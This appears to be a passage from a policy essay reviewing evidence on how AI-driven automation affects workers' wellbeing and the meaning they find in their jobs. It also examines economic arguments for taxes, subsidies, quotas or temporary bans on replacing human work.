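*Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* (Bähr, Batinic and Collischon, 2022) found similar evidence in a German survey of more than 9,000 people. The six functions accounted for about 70% of the association between unemployment and lower wellbeing. One of the six is financial strain, so the 70% is not a measure of lost meaning. People who had been unemployed for longer reported less of these benefits. This suggests that the loss grows over time, although the survey compared different people at one moment.

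Jahoda thought that only paid work could supply enough of the five latent functions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Paul and colleagues found only a small difference between employed people and students, and no significant difference between employed people and homemakers, though few studies had compared employed people with homemakers. Bähr and colleagues cite research in Germany and the United Kingdom in which volunteering increased the latent benefits.

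A job does not have to be prestigious or especially meaningful to provide these functions. In *The need for work*, a study of a representative sample of 998 Germans, even unskilled manual workers reported more time structure, contact, purpose and activity than people without jobs. Better jobs may provide more. Bähr and colleagues cite a study in which people in higher-level occupations had better access to these functions. They also cite one that surveyed people six times and found that those who returned to work regained some of the functions and felt less distress. A law that protected only certain callings would not protect warehouse workers from this loss. A teacher who lost her job would regain some of what she lost if she found another.

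### Does losing a job cause the harm?

Depression can lead to job loss, so comparing the mental health of employed and unemployed people may exaggerate the effect of unemployment. *Which is most important for mental health* reports that when people in a large British household panel became unemployed, their scores on a 36-point distress scale worsened by about 2.1 points, even after adjustment for changes in income and poverty. Following the same people over time rules out fixed differences between them as the explanation, but an illness that began during the study could still have led to both the job loss and the distress.

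Mass layoffs are a better test because a worker's own health rarely causes them, but the results conflict. In *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion*, American workers who were out of work in 2020 were about a third of a standard deviation less happy than those who had kept their jobs, though lost income may explain part of the difference. A systematic review, *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, includes a study of 6,867 older Americans in which losing a job because a business closed was not associated with depressive symptoms. It also includes a Belgian study of about 11,900 adults in which becoming poor was associated with more depression but becoming unemployed was not.

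The harm is therefore less certain than the story of Marienthal suggests. It may depend on a worker's age and on how easily they can retire or find another job.

### Retirement and the expectation to work

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used German data that followed people from working age into retirement. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but their satisfaction rose substantially when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. People who had been employed were about as satisfied after retiring as before.

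Jahoda's theory does not easily explain why unemployed people become happier when they retire, because Paul and colleagues found that retired people lack the latent functions about as much as unemployed people do. Hetschko and colleagues think the explanation is a social norm. People expect healthy adults of working age to have jobs but do not expect it of pensioners, so someone who retires no longer falls short of the norm. Their VoxEU summary, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, attributes most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment to the loss of identity that comes from falling short.

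Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021) write in *Happiness, Work, and Identity* that unemployment lowers people's life satisfaction but leaves their day-to-day feelings mostly unaffected. This fits better with the idea that unemployment changes how people judge themselves than with the idea that it leaves their days empty.

If the expectation to work causes much of the harm, the harm could fade as fewer people work. Susskind argues more broadly that work gives some people meaning but isn't necessary for it, and that the connection varies with the person, job, place and period. Plato and Aristotle thought that manual work and trade made people unfit to be citizens. In a recent survey of 17 advanced economies, only 25% of adults mentioned their job or career when asked what gave their lives meaning.

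Susskind's main objection is that all the evidence comes from societies in which most adults spend most of their time working and everyone knows it, whereas limits on AI are meant to address a different kind of future. If AI left most people without jobs, they might find meaning in whatever they did instead, as people already do in care, volunteering and hobbies. Jacobs's survey partly supports him. Most workers said they would leave their jobs in exchange for less than their full pay, and 57% of intrinsic workers said they would volunteer or care for others if a basic income replaced their job.

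Susskind shows that the present evidence might not apply to such a society, but he does not show that people would adapt to it. The refugees in Bangladesh had plenty of free time and, as Hussam and colleagues point out, could have organised a similar activity for themselves. They did not, although trauma, poverty and the restrictions of the camp may explain why. Most families in Marienthal were out of work together, which did not protect them, but they were also destitute and had grown up expecting to work.

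How the argument from norms affects the case for a limit depends on how many jobs AI takes. If it takes a few occupations, most adults will still work, and displaced people will still feel that they should. But they will have other jobs to give them back a routine, colleagues and standing, so a limit would mainly protect what they valued about their old occupation itself. If AI takes most jobs, other work will be scarce, but the expectation to work may weaken too. People would probably lose most during the transition, when jobs are scarce but others still judge them for not having one.

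## How AI changes the meaningful parts of a job

AI can replace workers, but people can also lose much of what they value in a job while keeping it. An employer can give AI the tasks a worker valued most, so that she spends her days checking and correcting its output. Even if her tasks stay the same, they may matter less to her once AI does them as well as she does. AI can also make a job more meaningful by taking over the drudgery and leaving more time for the rest.

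A rule that protects the number of jobs stops employers from replacing workers with AI, but not from giving AI the meaningful parts of their jobs. In Jacobs's model, the teacher who preferred her job to staying at home would lose 12 units of non-monetary value if her school replaced her with AI and kept paying her. Suppose a law requires the school to keep her, but the school gives the planning and explaining to software, and she values what remains of her job no more than being at home. She would lose the same 12 units even though the school obeyed the law.

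A rule that reserved planning and explaining for people would prevent that loss, but it would not help a teacher who is bothered that software in other schools explains fractions as well as she does.

### The work that remains

Bankins and Formosa argue that AI's effect on meaning depends largely on what work it leaves for people, which employers can decide. They describe three paths. AI can replace people in some tasks while they carry on with others. It can create new work looking after the AI, which they call "tending the machine". It can also amplify people by helping them do their existing work better. They distinguish between managing a machine, which can be varied and skilled, and minding it, which is usually repetitive.

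They judge each path by Hackman and Oldham's job features, leaving out feedback and adding a sense of belonging. The table shows what they expect.

| Role of AI | Example | Likely effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over simple tasks | Collating information for meetings | None, or a gain if the worker gets more interesting work |
| Takes over complex tasks | Shortlisting job applicants | A loss, unless the worker gets comparable new tasks |
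| Needs people to manage it | Training and supervising the system, and explaining its results | Mostly a gain, though managers may feel further from the people they serve |
| Needs people to mind it | Labelling data, or checking what an image-recognition system has identified | A loss |
| Amplifies people's work | Advising emergency operators on how serious a call is | A gain, provided the operators understand the system |

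A study of metro drivers found a mixed result when their employer introduced driverless trains and moved them to managing the system. The drivers gained administrative responsibility but found their work less significant overall, because they no longer felt directly responsible for passengers' safety.

One AI system can also affect two groups of workers in opposite ways. If a call centre uses AI to evaluate every call, the staff who train the operators get much better information, but the operators may feel constantly watched. Bankins and Formosa count freedom from intrusive monitoring as part of autonomy, so operators could lose autonomy even if AI takes over none of their tasks.

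Bankins and Formosa's paper contains no new data, and they say its main predictions still need testing. It also covers only AI that works within narrow domains. In 2023 they thought such systems were unlikely to automate many whole jobs, but that assumption is less safe now.

### Which tasks AI can reach

Whether AI leaves people with the better or the worse part of their jobs depends partly on which tasks it can do. Ranjit and colleagues recruited 202 American workers through the paid-survey site Prolific and had them rate 171 tasks from 22 occupations. They kept a task only if at least three workers knew it very well. For each task, workers answered 33 questions, such as whether it felt pointless, called for new ideas or helped them build relationships.

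To cover more of the economy, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o answer the same questions as a worker would for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. They counted a task as exposed to AI if it fell in the top quarter of an index that matches tasks to AI patents. They compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, all from work that people do mainly on computers. On seven of the 33 questions, the two groups' scores had a statistically significant difference of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

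| Feature of the task | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed tasks |
|---|---|
| Requires new ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| Makes the worker feel happy or positive | +0.13 |
| Gives freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.11 |
| Helps to build relationships | −0.15 |
| Requires awareness of other people's emotions | −0.21 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

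The tasks exposed to AI included an art director's first layout for a design and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters, while counselling students and mentoring new lecturers were less exposed. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that the central risk may be "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. All seven differences are small, and none of them comes from the survey's direct question about whether a task felt meaningful or worthwhile. Exposed tasks allow a little more creativity and freedom, and less exposed ones involve more contact with people, but neither group seems clearly more meaningful overall. If anything, the contact may matter more. Nikolova and Cnossen found that good relationships at work contributed more to felt meaning than autonomy or competence did, although they asked about colleagues and bosses,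 not students or clients.

The patent index is also a rough guide to what will happen to a task, because patents show what inventors have worked on, not what employers use. The index also counts a task as exposed whether AI could do it alone or only speed it up. The art director might lose the first layout to AI, or she might produce five layouts in the time one used to take and enjoy it.

The model-generated ratings need even more caution. On tasks that workers had also rated, GPT-4o's answers differed from theirs by about 1.1 points on average, nearly four times the largest difference in the table. Workers disagreed with one another almost as much, and random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74, but nearly three quarters of that improvement remained when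 the researchers shuffled the model's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks.

In one of the clearest disagreements, GPT-4o rated lawyers' drafting of wills, contracts and similar documents 0 out of 4 for pointlessness, while the human raters' average was 1.93.

Ranjit and colleagues repeated the comparison with the workers' ratings alone. Six of the seven differences were in the same direction as before, but the difference in creativity, which had been the largest, was not. The researchers suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were. But the survey was meant to learn how workers see their tasks, so it is odd to prefer the model's ratings to theirs. The evidence that AI reaches tasks workers enjoy and control is therefore better than the evidence that it reaches creative ones, though none of it is strong.

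### Taking the drudgery

Workers would gladly give some tasks to AI. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used the same 202 workers' answers about the same 171 tasks. They combined five questions, based on Graeber's idea of pointless jobs, into a score for how pointless a task felt. They compared this score with how much workers wanted AI to do the task, from "not at all" to "entirely".

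Workers' wish to hand a task over to AI was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale when the task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher. They also thought AI would need less help from them with such tasks, by about 0.22 points. Workers found processing loan applications pointless, for example, but not planning fundraising events. The scores also varied within a single job. One nurse found great purpose in ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests but less in recording patients' vital signs.

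If employers followed these preferences, AI would take over record-keeping and leave diagnosis to nurses, and nursing would probably become more meaningful. There is little sign that this will happen by itself. In the larger study, seven questions separated the tasks more exposed to AI from those less exposed, and none of the seven was among the five about pointlessness. AI therefore does not seem especially likely to take over the tasks that workers want to lose. Ranjit and colleagues also point out that managers, software vendors and technical teams usually decide what to automate, often under pressure to cut costs.

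A task that feels pointless may still be useful. Ghia and colleagues note that tedious tasks may keep an organisation accountable or within the law. Recording vital signs may bore the nurse but still protect the patient, so the gain from giving that task to AI depends on the AI keeping the record reliably. The workers were also judging whether AI could do a task, and they may not have known what it could do.

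Dull tasks can also be useful to the worker. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe earlier research on an organisation that automated its simple customer service requests. Its employees then spent more of their time giving emotional support and found the work more meaningful. But they were less satisfied in another way, because the easy requests had given them a rest between the hard ones.

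*Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* reports that working with AI can moderately improve employees' motivation, partly because their work becomes more meaningful and they become more confident in their creativity.

### What robots did to factory work

Industrial robots mostly do routine manual tasks such as lifting and handling, so they are a useful test of the hope that machines will take the drudgery. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combines surveys of workers in 20 European countries and 14 industries, from 2010, 2015 and 2021, with the number of robots per 10,000 workers in each industry. It uses instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of robots from other changes in the same industries.

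Where the number of robots doubled, workers rated their work 0.9% less meaningful and reported 1% less autonomy. The surveys covered people at work, so these declines reflect the jobs that remained rather than job losses, and a law against dismissals would not have prevented them.

The effect is small. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, a summary by the same researchers, puts the average worker's loss of meaningfulness at 3.4%, based on a 389% rise in robots per worker between 2005 and 2020. The researchers seem to have counted a 0.9% loss for every 100% rise. But a 389% rise is a little over two doublings, so at 0.9% per doubling the loss would be about 2%. The scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a 2% loss is one point, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a 3.4% loss is still less than a fifth.

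Workers' sense of meaning fell by about the same amount whatever their education, skills or tasks, but only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy. People in the same industries who worked with computers lost none, probably because many of them were programming or supervising the robots. The difference in autonomy fits Bankins and Formosa's distinction between managing a machine and minding one, but that distinction doesn't explain why the computer users also found their work less meaningful.

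On average, robots did not make factory work more meaningful, though they could have done so by taking over its dullest parts. Brookings warns that it is unclear whether this result will carry over to generative AI, which can do writing, analysis and other skilled work.

### When people only approve the result

Experiments on writing come closer to the case of a worker who keeps her job but loses its best part. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT on the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

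- AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story, and the student only approved or rejected its output.
- The student came up with the idea and the outline, and AI drafted and edited.
- The student and AI worked together at every stage.

Students who only approved the output were less satisfied with the process than the other two groups. Their rating of their flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, while the other groups' ratings did not fall as much. In essays written afterwards, they expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI. One felt "super removed from the content of the story".

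Some of these differences are uncertain. Hosanagar and Ahn found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how much their satisfaction and flexibility ratings changed between the two days. After correction for the number of themes tested, the difference in partnership was still significant, but the difference in pride narrowly missed significance. A language model did most of the coding of the essays, and a person checked a fifth of them.

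Giving AI the creative part did not save time, either. Students in all three groups took about equally long, and the stories improved less when students only approved them than when they worked with AI throughout (by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale). An employer with these results would have had no reason to take the interesting work away from people. But the students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Letting a current model do everything might well be faster and better, and then the employer would have to choose between output and the worker's satisfaction. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the loss of satisfaction to last even as models improve, because they think it comes from a wish for control and ownership. That is plausible, but they tested only one model.

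Using AI for one task may also change how people feel about the next. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments with 3,500 people, published by Suqing Wu and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. Participants did office writing, such as drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both unaided. When the ChatGPT users went back to working without it, their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

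The researchers think people felt disconnected from work whose outcome they did not fully control. That would explain why a task done with ChatGPT might feel empty, but the drop came in the unaided task that followed. A simpler explanation may be that writing an email from scratch feels more tedious to someone who has just watched a machine write one in seconds.

One remedy the researchers suggest is for employers to rotate staff between AI-assisted and independent tasks. This fits poorly with their own finding that moving from one to the other lowered motivation. Human-only rules have the same problem, since teachers would make that move every day if a rule reserved marking for them but allowed AI to plan their lessons. Each participant did only two tasks, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect would wear off.

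Better evidence would come from following professionals whose employers gave AI the core of their work. The best-known such study reported that satisfaction fell among scientists in a materials laboratory, but MIT has since disavowed the study, and its finding is unreliable.

### When a machine does it as well

Bankins and Formosa discuss AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system for working out the structure of proteins, which helps researchers develop treatments for disease. Some scientists spent years learning to find these structures by experiment, and AlphaFold can do it faster and more accurately. A scientist might be delighted that cures are coming sooner and still wonder what she is contributing. If she moves on to an equally important part of the research, her work may become more significant. If she keeps doing the old experiments, her skills and tasks stay the same, but she has much less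 reason to think they matter.

This doesn't happen to every skill. Chess players still train for years, although computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. They play against each other, so the strength of computers doesn't change who wins. The scientist, by contrast, is trying to get the structure right, and it makes little difference to patients whether she or AlphaFold finds it.

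Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment shows a mild version of the same effect. The students took a test of verbal creativity before writing their stories. Without AI, students who scored ten points higher on the test wrote stories rated about 0.14 points higher on the seven-point scale. With AI, the test no longer predicted how good a story was, even though many students still had a large part in the writing.

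Other people's opinions of a job also matter. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 people in early 2024, eight each from information technology, restaurants and bars, and medicine. They asked about meaningfulness and "decency" (basic conditions such as hours, pay and security) and had each person imagine working with an AI of their choice. The technology workers and doctors expected better hours but a poorer social image, because they thought people would wrongly believe that AI did most of their work. The service workers expected no improvement in their hours but higher standing, because they thought working with AI would look impressive.

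These were guesses about the future from a small group, and only two of the eight service workers had tried ChatGPT. Still, they suggest a drawback that Ghia and colleagues' question about handing over pointless tasks would not capture. A doctor might be glad to give AI her paperwork and then find that her patients think AI makes the diagnoses too.

If the law required a doctor to make every diagnosis, patients would have good reason to give her the credit. A human-only rule would do less for a scientist, who could still compare her results with AlphaFold's.

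## Why markets might automate too much meaningful work

AI may take something valuable from workers, but that alone does not show that anyone should stop it. The case for a limit also depends on a third claim, that markets do not preserve enough meaningful work. There is a good argument that they already preserve about the right amount. People who love a job will accept lower pay, so a machine has to cost even less to replace them.

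Suppose an illustrator earns $60,000 a year at a studio. Her next-best job would pay $55,000, but she would give up $20,000 a year of that to keep illustrating. Her reservation pay, the least she would accept to stay, is $35,000. If an AI system can do her work equally well for $40,000 a year, the studio will pay her no more than that, but she can keep the job by agreeing to, say, $38,000. She would earn $22,000 less than before but still be better off than in the other job.

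If the AI costs $10,000, no such deal is possible. Replacing her costs $10,000 for the system and $20,000 in lost enjoyment, but it frees her to do other work worth $55,000, for a net gain of $25,000 a year. The studio saves $50,000 and she loses $25,000, so the studio could compensate her in full and still come out ahead. Nothing requires it to, which is a reason for severance pay or better benefits, but not obviously for a rule that keeps her drawing.

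The answer changes if her work also benefits other people by $30,000 a year, perhaps because she trains beginners who go on to work elsewhere. Replacing her then gains $25,000 a year but loses the $30,000 benefit to others, a net loss of $5,000. The studio replaces her anyway, because neither she nor the studio receives the $30,000. This is an externality, an effect on others that the people making the decision neither pay for nor get paid for. A subsidy of $30,000 a year would fix this, because the studio would then pay her up to $40,000.

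The $30,000 must be a benefit to people other than the illustrator. Her own love of the work already reduces the lowest pay she would accept, so including it here would count it twice. The result also depends on the price of AI. If AI cost $2,000 a year, replacing her would be better by $3,000, even after counting the benefit to others.

Market failures of this kind may matter more than they used to. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful people find their occupations with estimates from 2013 and 2023 of which occupations machines could take over. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. In the 2023 estimates, which account for large language models, that pattern weakens or even reverses, and the exposed occupations include teachers and therapists. These estimates measure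 exposure, not job losses, but they suggest that AI will more often compete for work that people would pay to keep.

### When a planner would keep people working

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask how a planner maximizing total wellbeing would divide up work as machines improved. A planner who ignored what people get from their jobs besides pay would phase out the least productive workers first, and eventually everyone. Korinek and Juelfs then add "amenities", such as identity, structure and meaning, which grow with the hours a person works.

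With amenities in the model, the planner never phases out the work of some people, however little they produce. The condition is:

α × x′(0) > v′(1)

Here α is the strength of the amenities in a person's job, x′(0) is the wellbeing from the first bit of amenity, and v′(1) is the wellbeing lost by giving up the first hour of free time. The condition holds when a person's first hour of work gives her more wellbeing than the hour of leisure it replaces. Anyone who would need more than her full pay to leave her job meets this condition, and about a quarter of the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would. Korinek and Juelfs also allow for people whom no amount of money could compensate.

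This supports a limit on AI less than it seems to. The planner might keep such a person working for only a few hours a week. That person might not need an employer either, since someone with enough other income could work unpaid. Working without an employer would suit the illustrator better than a teacher, who needs pupils.

The model also assumes that the strength of the amenities is fixed for each person, whether or not anyone needs the work. If a job is meaningful because the worker is needed, as may be true for the scientist overtaken by AlphaFold, better machines would make it less meaningful, and the planner would have less reason to keep it.

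Customers may also keep people in work because they want a human. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If machines could do everything as well as people, such jobs would survive only under three conditions:

- Customers can tell the difference. A robot priest might hide what it is, perhaps by making deliberate small mistakes.
- They still prefer a person when the machine's record is as good or better. Someone facing trial might not, if artificial judges were fairer.
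- They have enough income, from wages or anything else, to pay for human services.

When all three conditions hold, the market protects the job without a rule, because the price reflects the customer's preference. If customers would pay the studio $30,000 a year more for drawings by a person, the studio would keep the illustrator even if AI cost $10,000.

### The subsidy

Korinek and Juelfs derive the subsidy that would correct people's decisions about how much to work. In words, it is:

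Subsidy = (benefit of the extra work to everyone else + benefit to the worker that she overlooks) ÷ wellbeing she gets from an extra dollar

The first term is the externality, the effect a person's work has on others. Korinek and Juelfs give social connections and political stability as examples of what work can provide. The second is the internality, an effect on the person's own wellbeing that they fail to take into account. For example, someone might stay at home and be lonely when a job with regular hours and company would make them happier. The division converts wellbeing into money.

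Suppose the illustrator believes illustrating is worth only $12,000 a year more to her than the other job, when it is worth $20,000 more. So she refuses to work for less than $43,000. If AI costs $40,000, she leaves, although she would have been better off staying for $38,000. An $8,000 subsidy, equal to the value she overlooks, would offset the mistake.

Either term can be negative, in which case the subsidy becomes a tax. Commuters slow each other down, and people who work long hours to gain status lower the status of others. People may also convince themselves that they live for their jobs when they would be happier at home.

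The formula has no term for the meaning that a worker correctly sees in her own job. However much the illustrator loves drawing, that love earns her no subsidy unless it benefits other people or she underestimates it. The benefits to others that Korinek and Juelfs mention come from having any job. A warehouse job may contribute as much to political stability as a teaching job, so these benefits are a better reason to subsidise employment in general than to protect meaningful work.

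Korinek and Juelfs don't estimate the size of either term. They doubt that people could agree on what the benefits to others are, and think society would do better in the long run to provide those benefits in some other way. But they accept that during the transition governments may want to support jobs for people who want them, since it may take a new generation to feel at home in a life without work.

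### Other ways the bargain can fail

**Wages may not fall.** When AI costs $40,000, the illustrator keeps her job only if the studio can cut her pay by at least a third. A union contract or a company pay scale may prevent that, and the studio does not know the lowest pay she would accept, which she has good reason to hide. If the lowest salary it can offer is $50,000, buying the AI saves the studio $10,000 and leaves her $15,000 worse off. She loses the job, although both she and the studio could have gained from a lower wage.

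Taxes can also distort firms' decisions about what to automate. Economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue that the last tasks firms automate add little productivity but still displace workers. They estimate that modest tax reforms could raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and that an extra tax on automation would then improve efficiency.

Income tax can also favour meaningful jobs, because enjoyment isn't taxed. Suppose the illustrator pays 30% on all her wages and values illustrating at $20,000 after tax. Her other job would leave her $38,500, so she would stay for $18,500 after tax, or about $26,400 before tax. That is well below the $35,000 she would need without the tax, so the studio would sometimes keep her when replacing her would be better overall. Whether taxes cause too much automation of meaningful work therefore depends on whether displaced workers would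 move to other taxed jobs or stop working.

**Workers may have no say over their tasks.** With a salary of $60,000, the illustrator is $25,000 a year better off than in her other job, so the studio can make her work much worse before she leaves. Suppose it gives the drawing to AI and keeps her to check the results. This saves the studio $3,000 but makes the job worth $15,000 less to her. She would have taken a $5,000 pay cut to keep drawing, leaving both better off, but studios seldom ask, and employment contracts rarely specify who does which task.

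Illustrators might hear that a studio no longer lets people draw, and the studio might then have to pay its next recruit more. But this pressure only works if other studios still let people draw. Korinek and Juelfs's model cannot represent this problem, because employers in it have no control over how good a job is. A law against replacing illustrators would not solve the problem either.

**People with less money can give up less pay to do meaningful work.** If the illustrator had debts, she might give up only $5,000 a year to keep drawing, so the lowest pay she would accept would be $50,000. AI costing $40,000 would then replace her, even though she loved the work just as much. Nobody sells insurance against this.

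Korinek and Juelfs point out that people cannot insure themselves against their skills losing value over the long run, and that the median American family's wealth covers only about two years of income. Workers who lose income without compensation also have to accept worse conditions to get by. If AI took the better-paid alternatives as well, the illustrator might draw for $10,000 a year. She would still have her job, but hardly anyone would call that a success. The direct remedy is income support, which would also let more people choose work they care about.

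**Displaced workers cannot borrow enough.** *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) studies people who lose income when machines take over their work and recover some of it later, after finding or training for a new occupation. Lenders will not let them borrow as much as they would like against their later earnings, so a dollar in the first hard years is worth far more to them than a dollar later. Firms decide how fast to automate by comparing profits over time at the market interest rate, so they don't consider that they are cutting workers' incomes when workers most need the money.

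Slowing automation moves income into those early years. If the government also helps workers change occupations, this can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. Beraja and Zorzi fitted a fuller version of their model to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. In this version, the best tax on automation starts at roughly 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, instead of 16.

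In this version, the tax helps displaced workers as much as a 0.80% rise in their consumption would, but other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, compared with 4% in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper, so the estimate depends heavily on the details of the model. Giving each displaced worker about $20,000 would help them as much as the tax, but Beraja and Zorzi consider that expensive for the government.

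The argument supports slowing automation wherever displaced workers have little savings, whether or not their work was meaningful, and then letting the automation finish.

### Firms that lose each other's customers

An economy can keep running without wages, because machines can produce things for other machines and people can spend income from shares, land or benefits. People often worry that if machines take the jobs, nobody will be left to buy what the machines make, but Korinek and Juelfs call this a fallacy. Without wages or some other income, though, most people would be destitute.

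This objection does not apply to a narrower version of the worry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector of identical competing firms whose workers also buy from the sector. A firm that automates a task keeps all the wages it saves, but the resulting loss in spending is spread across all the firms.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and people spend half their income in the sector, so each displaced worker spends $35 less there. Suppose also that automating a task carries an extra cost, which rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.

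With many firms, each one barely notices the $35 in lost sales, so it keeps automating until the extra cost reaches $70, at 70% of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would count the $35 and stop at 35%. Each would then earn about $6 more per $100 of its original wage bill than if nobody had automated. At 70%, the lost sales cancel the whole gain, and the workers are worse off too.

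The gap grows with the number of firms, and a monopolist would have none, because all the lost customers would be its own. Better AI widens the gap, since each firm also hopes to take business from its rivals. Falling wages do not close it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies:

| Policy | Effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining displaced workers | Narrows it | Workers recover more of their income |
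| Universal basic income | None | The payment is the same however much firms automate |
| Tax on profits | None | The most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Narrows it | Workers spend some of the profits in the sector |
| Agreements among firms | Narrows it at best | Each firm gains by breaking the agreement |
| Tax on each automated task | Closes it | Each firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |

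In the example, the right tax is about $35 per task. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, they would spend more than before, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy instead of a tax.

In the model, money that leaves the sector is gone. But owners who save $70 on a task invest the money or spend it elsewhere, which adds to demand in other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with several sectors would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one would hurt the rest, but they count the workers' lost spending and leave out the owners' extra spending. They did test the effect of owners spending more in the sector itself, and found that it narrows the gap without closing it in realistic cases. Workers are also unlikely to spend half their income in their own sector unless that sector is most of the economy.

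Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce it. Even if they are right, their model includes only wages, profits and spending, so the tax on replacing an illustrator would be the same as the tax on replacing a telemarketer with the same pay.

### Taxes, subsidies and bans

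Most of these models support a tax or subsidy rather than a ban. If a job brings $30,000 a year of benefit to other people, a subsidy of that size keeps a person in it for as long as that is worthwhile and lets AI take over once it is cheap enough. A human-only rule would keep the illustrator even if AI cost $2,000. If the problem is that displaced workers lack income or credit, paying them addresses it more directly than a tax, subsidy or ban. How well governments can run such subsidies is a separate question.

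A ban does have the advantage that its effect on the number of jobs does not depend on the government's guess about costs. The standard comparison comes from 1974, when Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a regulator should set a price and let firms choose the amount, or set the amount directly. If the regulator knows all the costs, it makes no difference. If the regulator is unsure about costs, the advantage of a price is approximately:

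Advantage of a price = σ² × (C″ − |B″|) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, C″ is how quickly the cost of one more unit rises, and |B″| is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. A fixed quantity is better when the benefit of one more unit falls faster than its cost rises.

Suppose the government wants to keep 6,000 human jobs in an occupation. It expects the cost of keeping one more job to rise by $5,000 with every thousand jobs kept, reaching $30,000 at 6,000, but the actual cost could be $10,000 higher or lower. With a subsidy of $30,000 per job, employers keep 4,000 jobs if the cost is high and 8,000 if it is low. A quota of 6,000 keeps that number in either case.

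If each job benefits other people by $30,000 however many jobs there are, the subsidy is better than the quota by $10 million a year, because it keeps more jobs when they are cheap to keep. But if the benefit of one more job falls steadily from $60,000 at 4,000 jobs to nothing at 8,000, losing the last few thousand jobs would do great harm, and the quota is better by $20 million a year.

The benefits of an occupation could fall steeply if it shrinks below the minimum size it needs to survive. Below some number of illustrators, the art schools might close, leaving nobody to train the next generation. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price could bring disastrously few planes, so it is better to order the number needed.

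This supports reserving a minimum number of jobs for people, but a human-only rule reserves all of them. That would be the right quota only if losing the first few jobs did serious harm. Weitzman also found that prices do better than quotas when there are many producers whose costs vary independently. Schools fit this description, and a subsidy would let those that gain most from AI switch while the others kept their teachers.

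Legal economists Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's case for quotas assumes a single fixed tax rate. A government could instead pay more per job as the number of jobs fell, or change the rate when it learned it had misjudged. The case for a quota is therefore strongest where legislatures act too slowly to keep up with the falling price of AI.

Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* extends the comparison between prices and quantity limits to harms that build up over time. For greenhouse gases, it found that a price had several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. The loss of an occupation's skills may build up in a similar way. One bad year of hiring hardly changes the number of trained teachers, so there is time to raise a subsidy that turns out to be too low.

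A temporary ban makes more sense when nobody knows how much harm a technology will do and the harm may be permanent. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries can no longer stop using it. They suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that pupils learn less with them.

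Every year without bad news makes disaster less likely, so the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that there is a 20% chance of disaster and that half of industries could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology would also do more damage.

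In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the ideal policy is a tax set separately for each industry, but that requires detailed knowledge of the harm in each. Where governments lack that knowledge, they show that banning the technology until a set date in the industries where it would do the most harm can be better than no rule.

An occupation could fit this description, since if schools stopped hiring teachers for 20 years, the decision would be slow to reverse. The evidence on how much displaced workers lose is mixed. But the ban in the model is temporary, and waiting is useful only because people learn in the meantime. In the model, they learn at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. To learn about teaching, they would have to see what happened to teachers in places that let AI replace them, so they would learn more from a ban in some places than from a ban everywhere.

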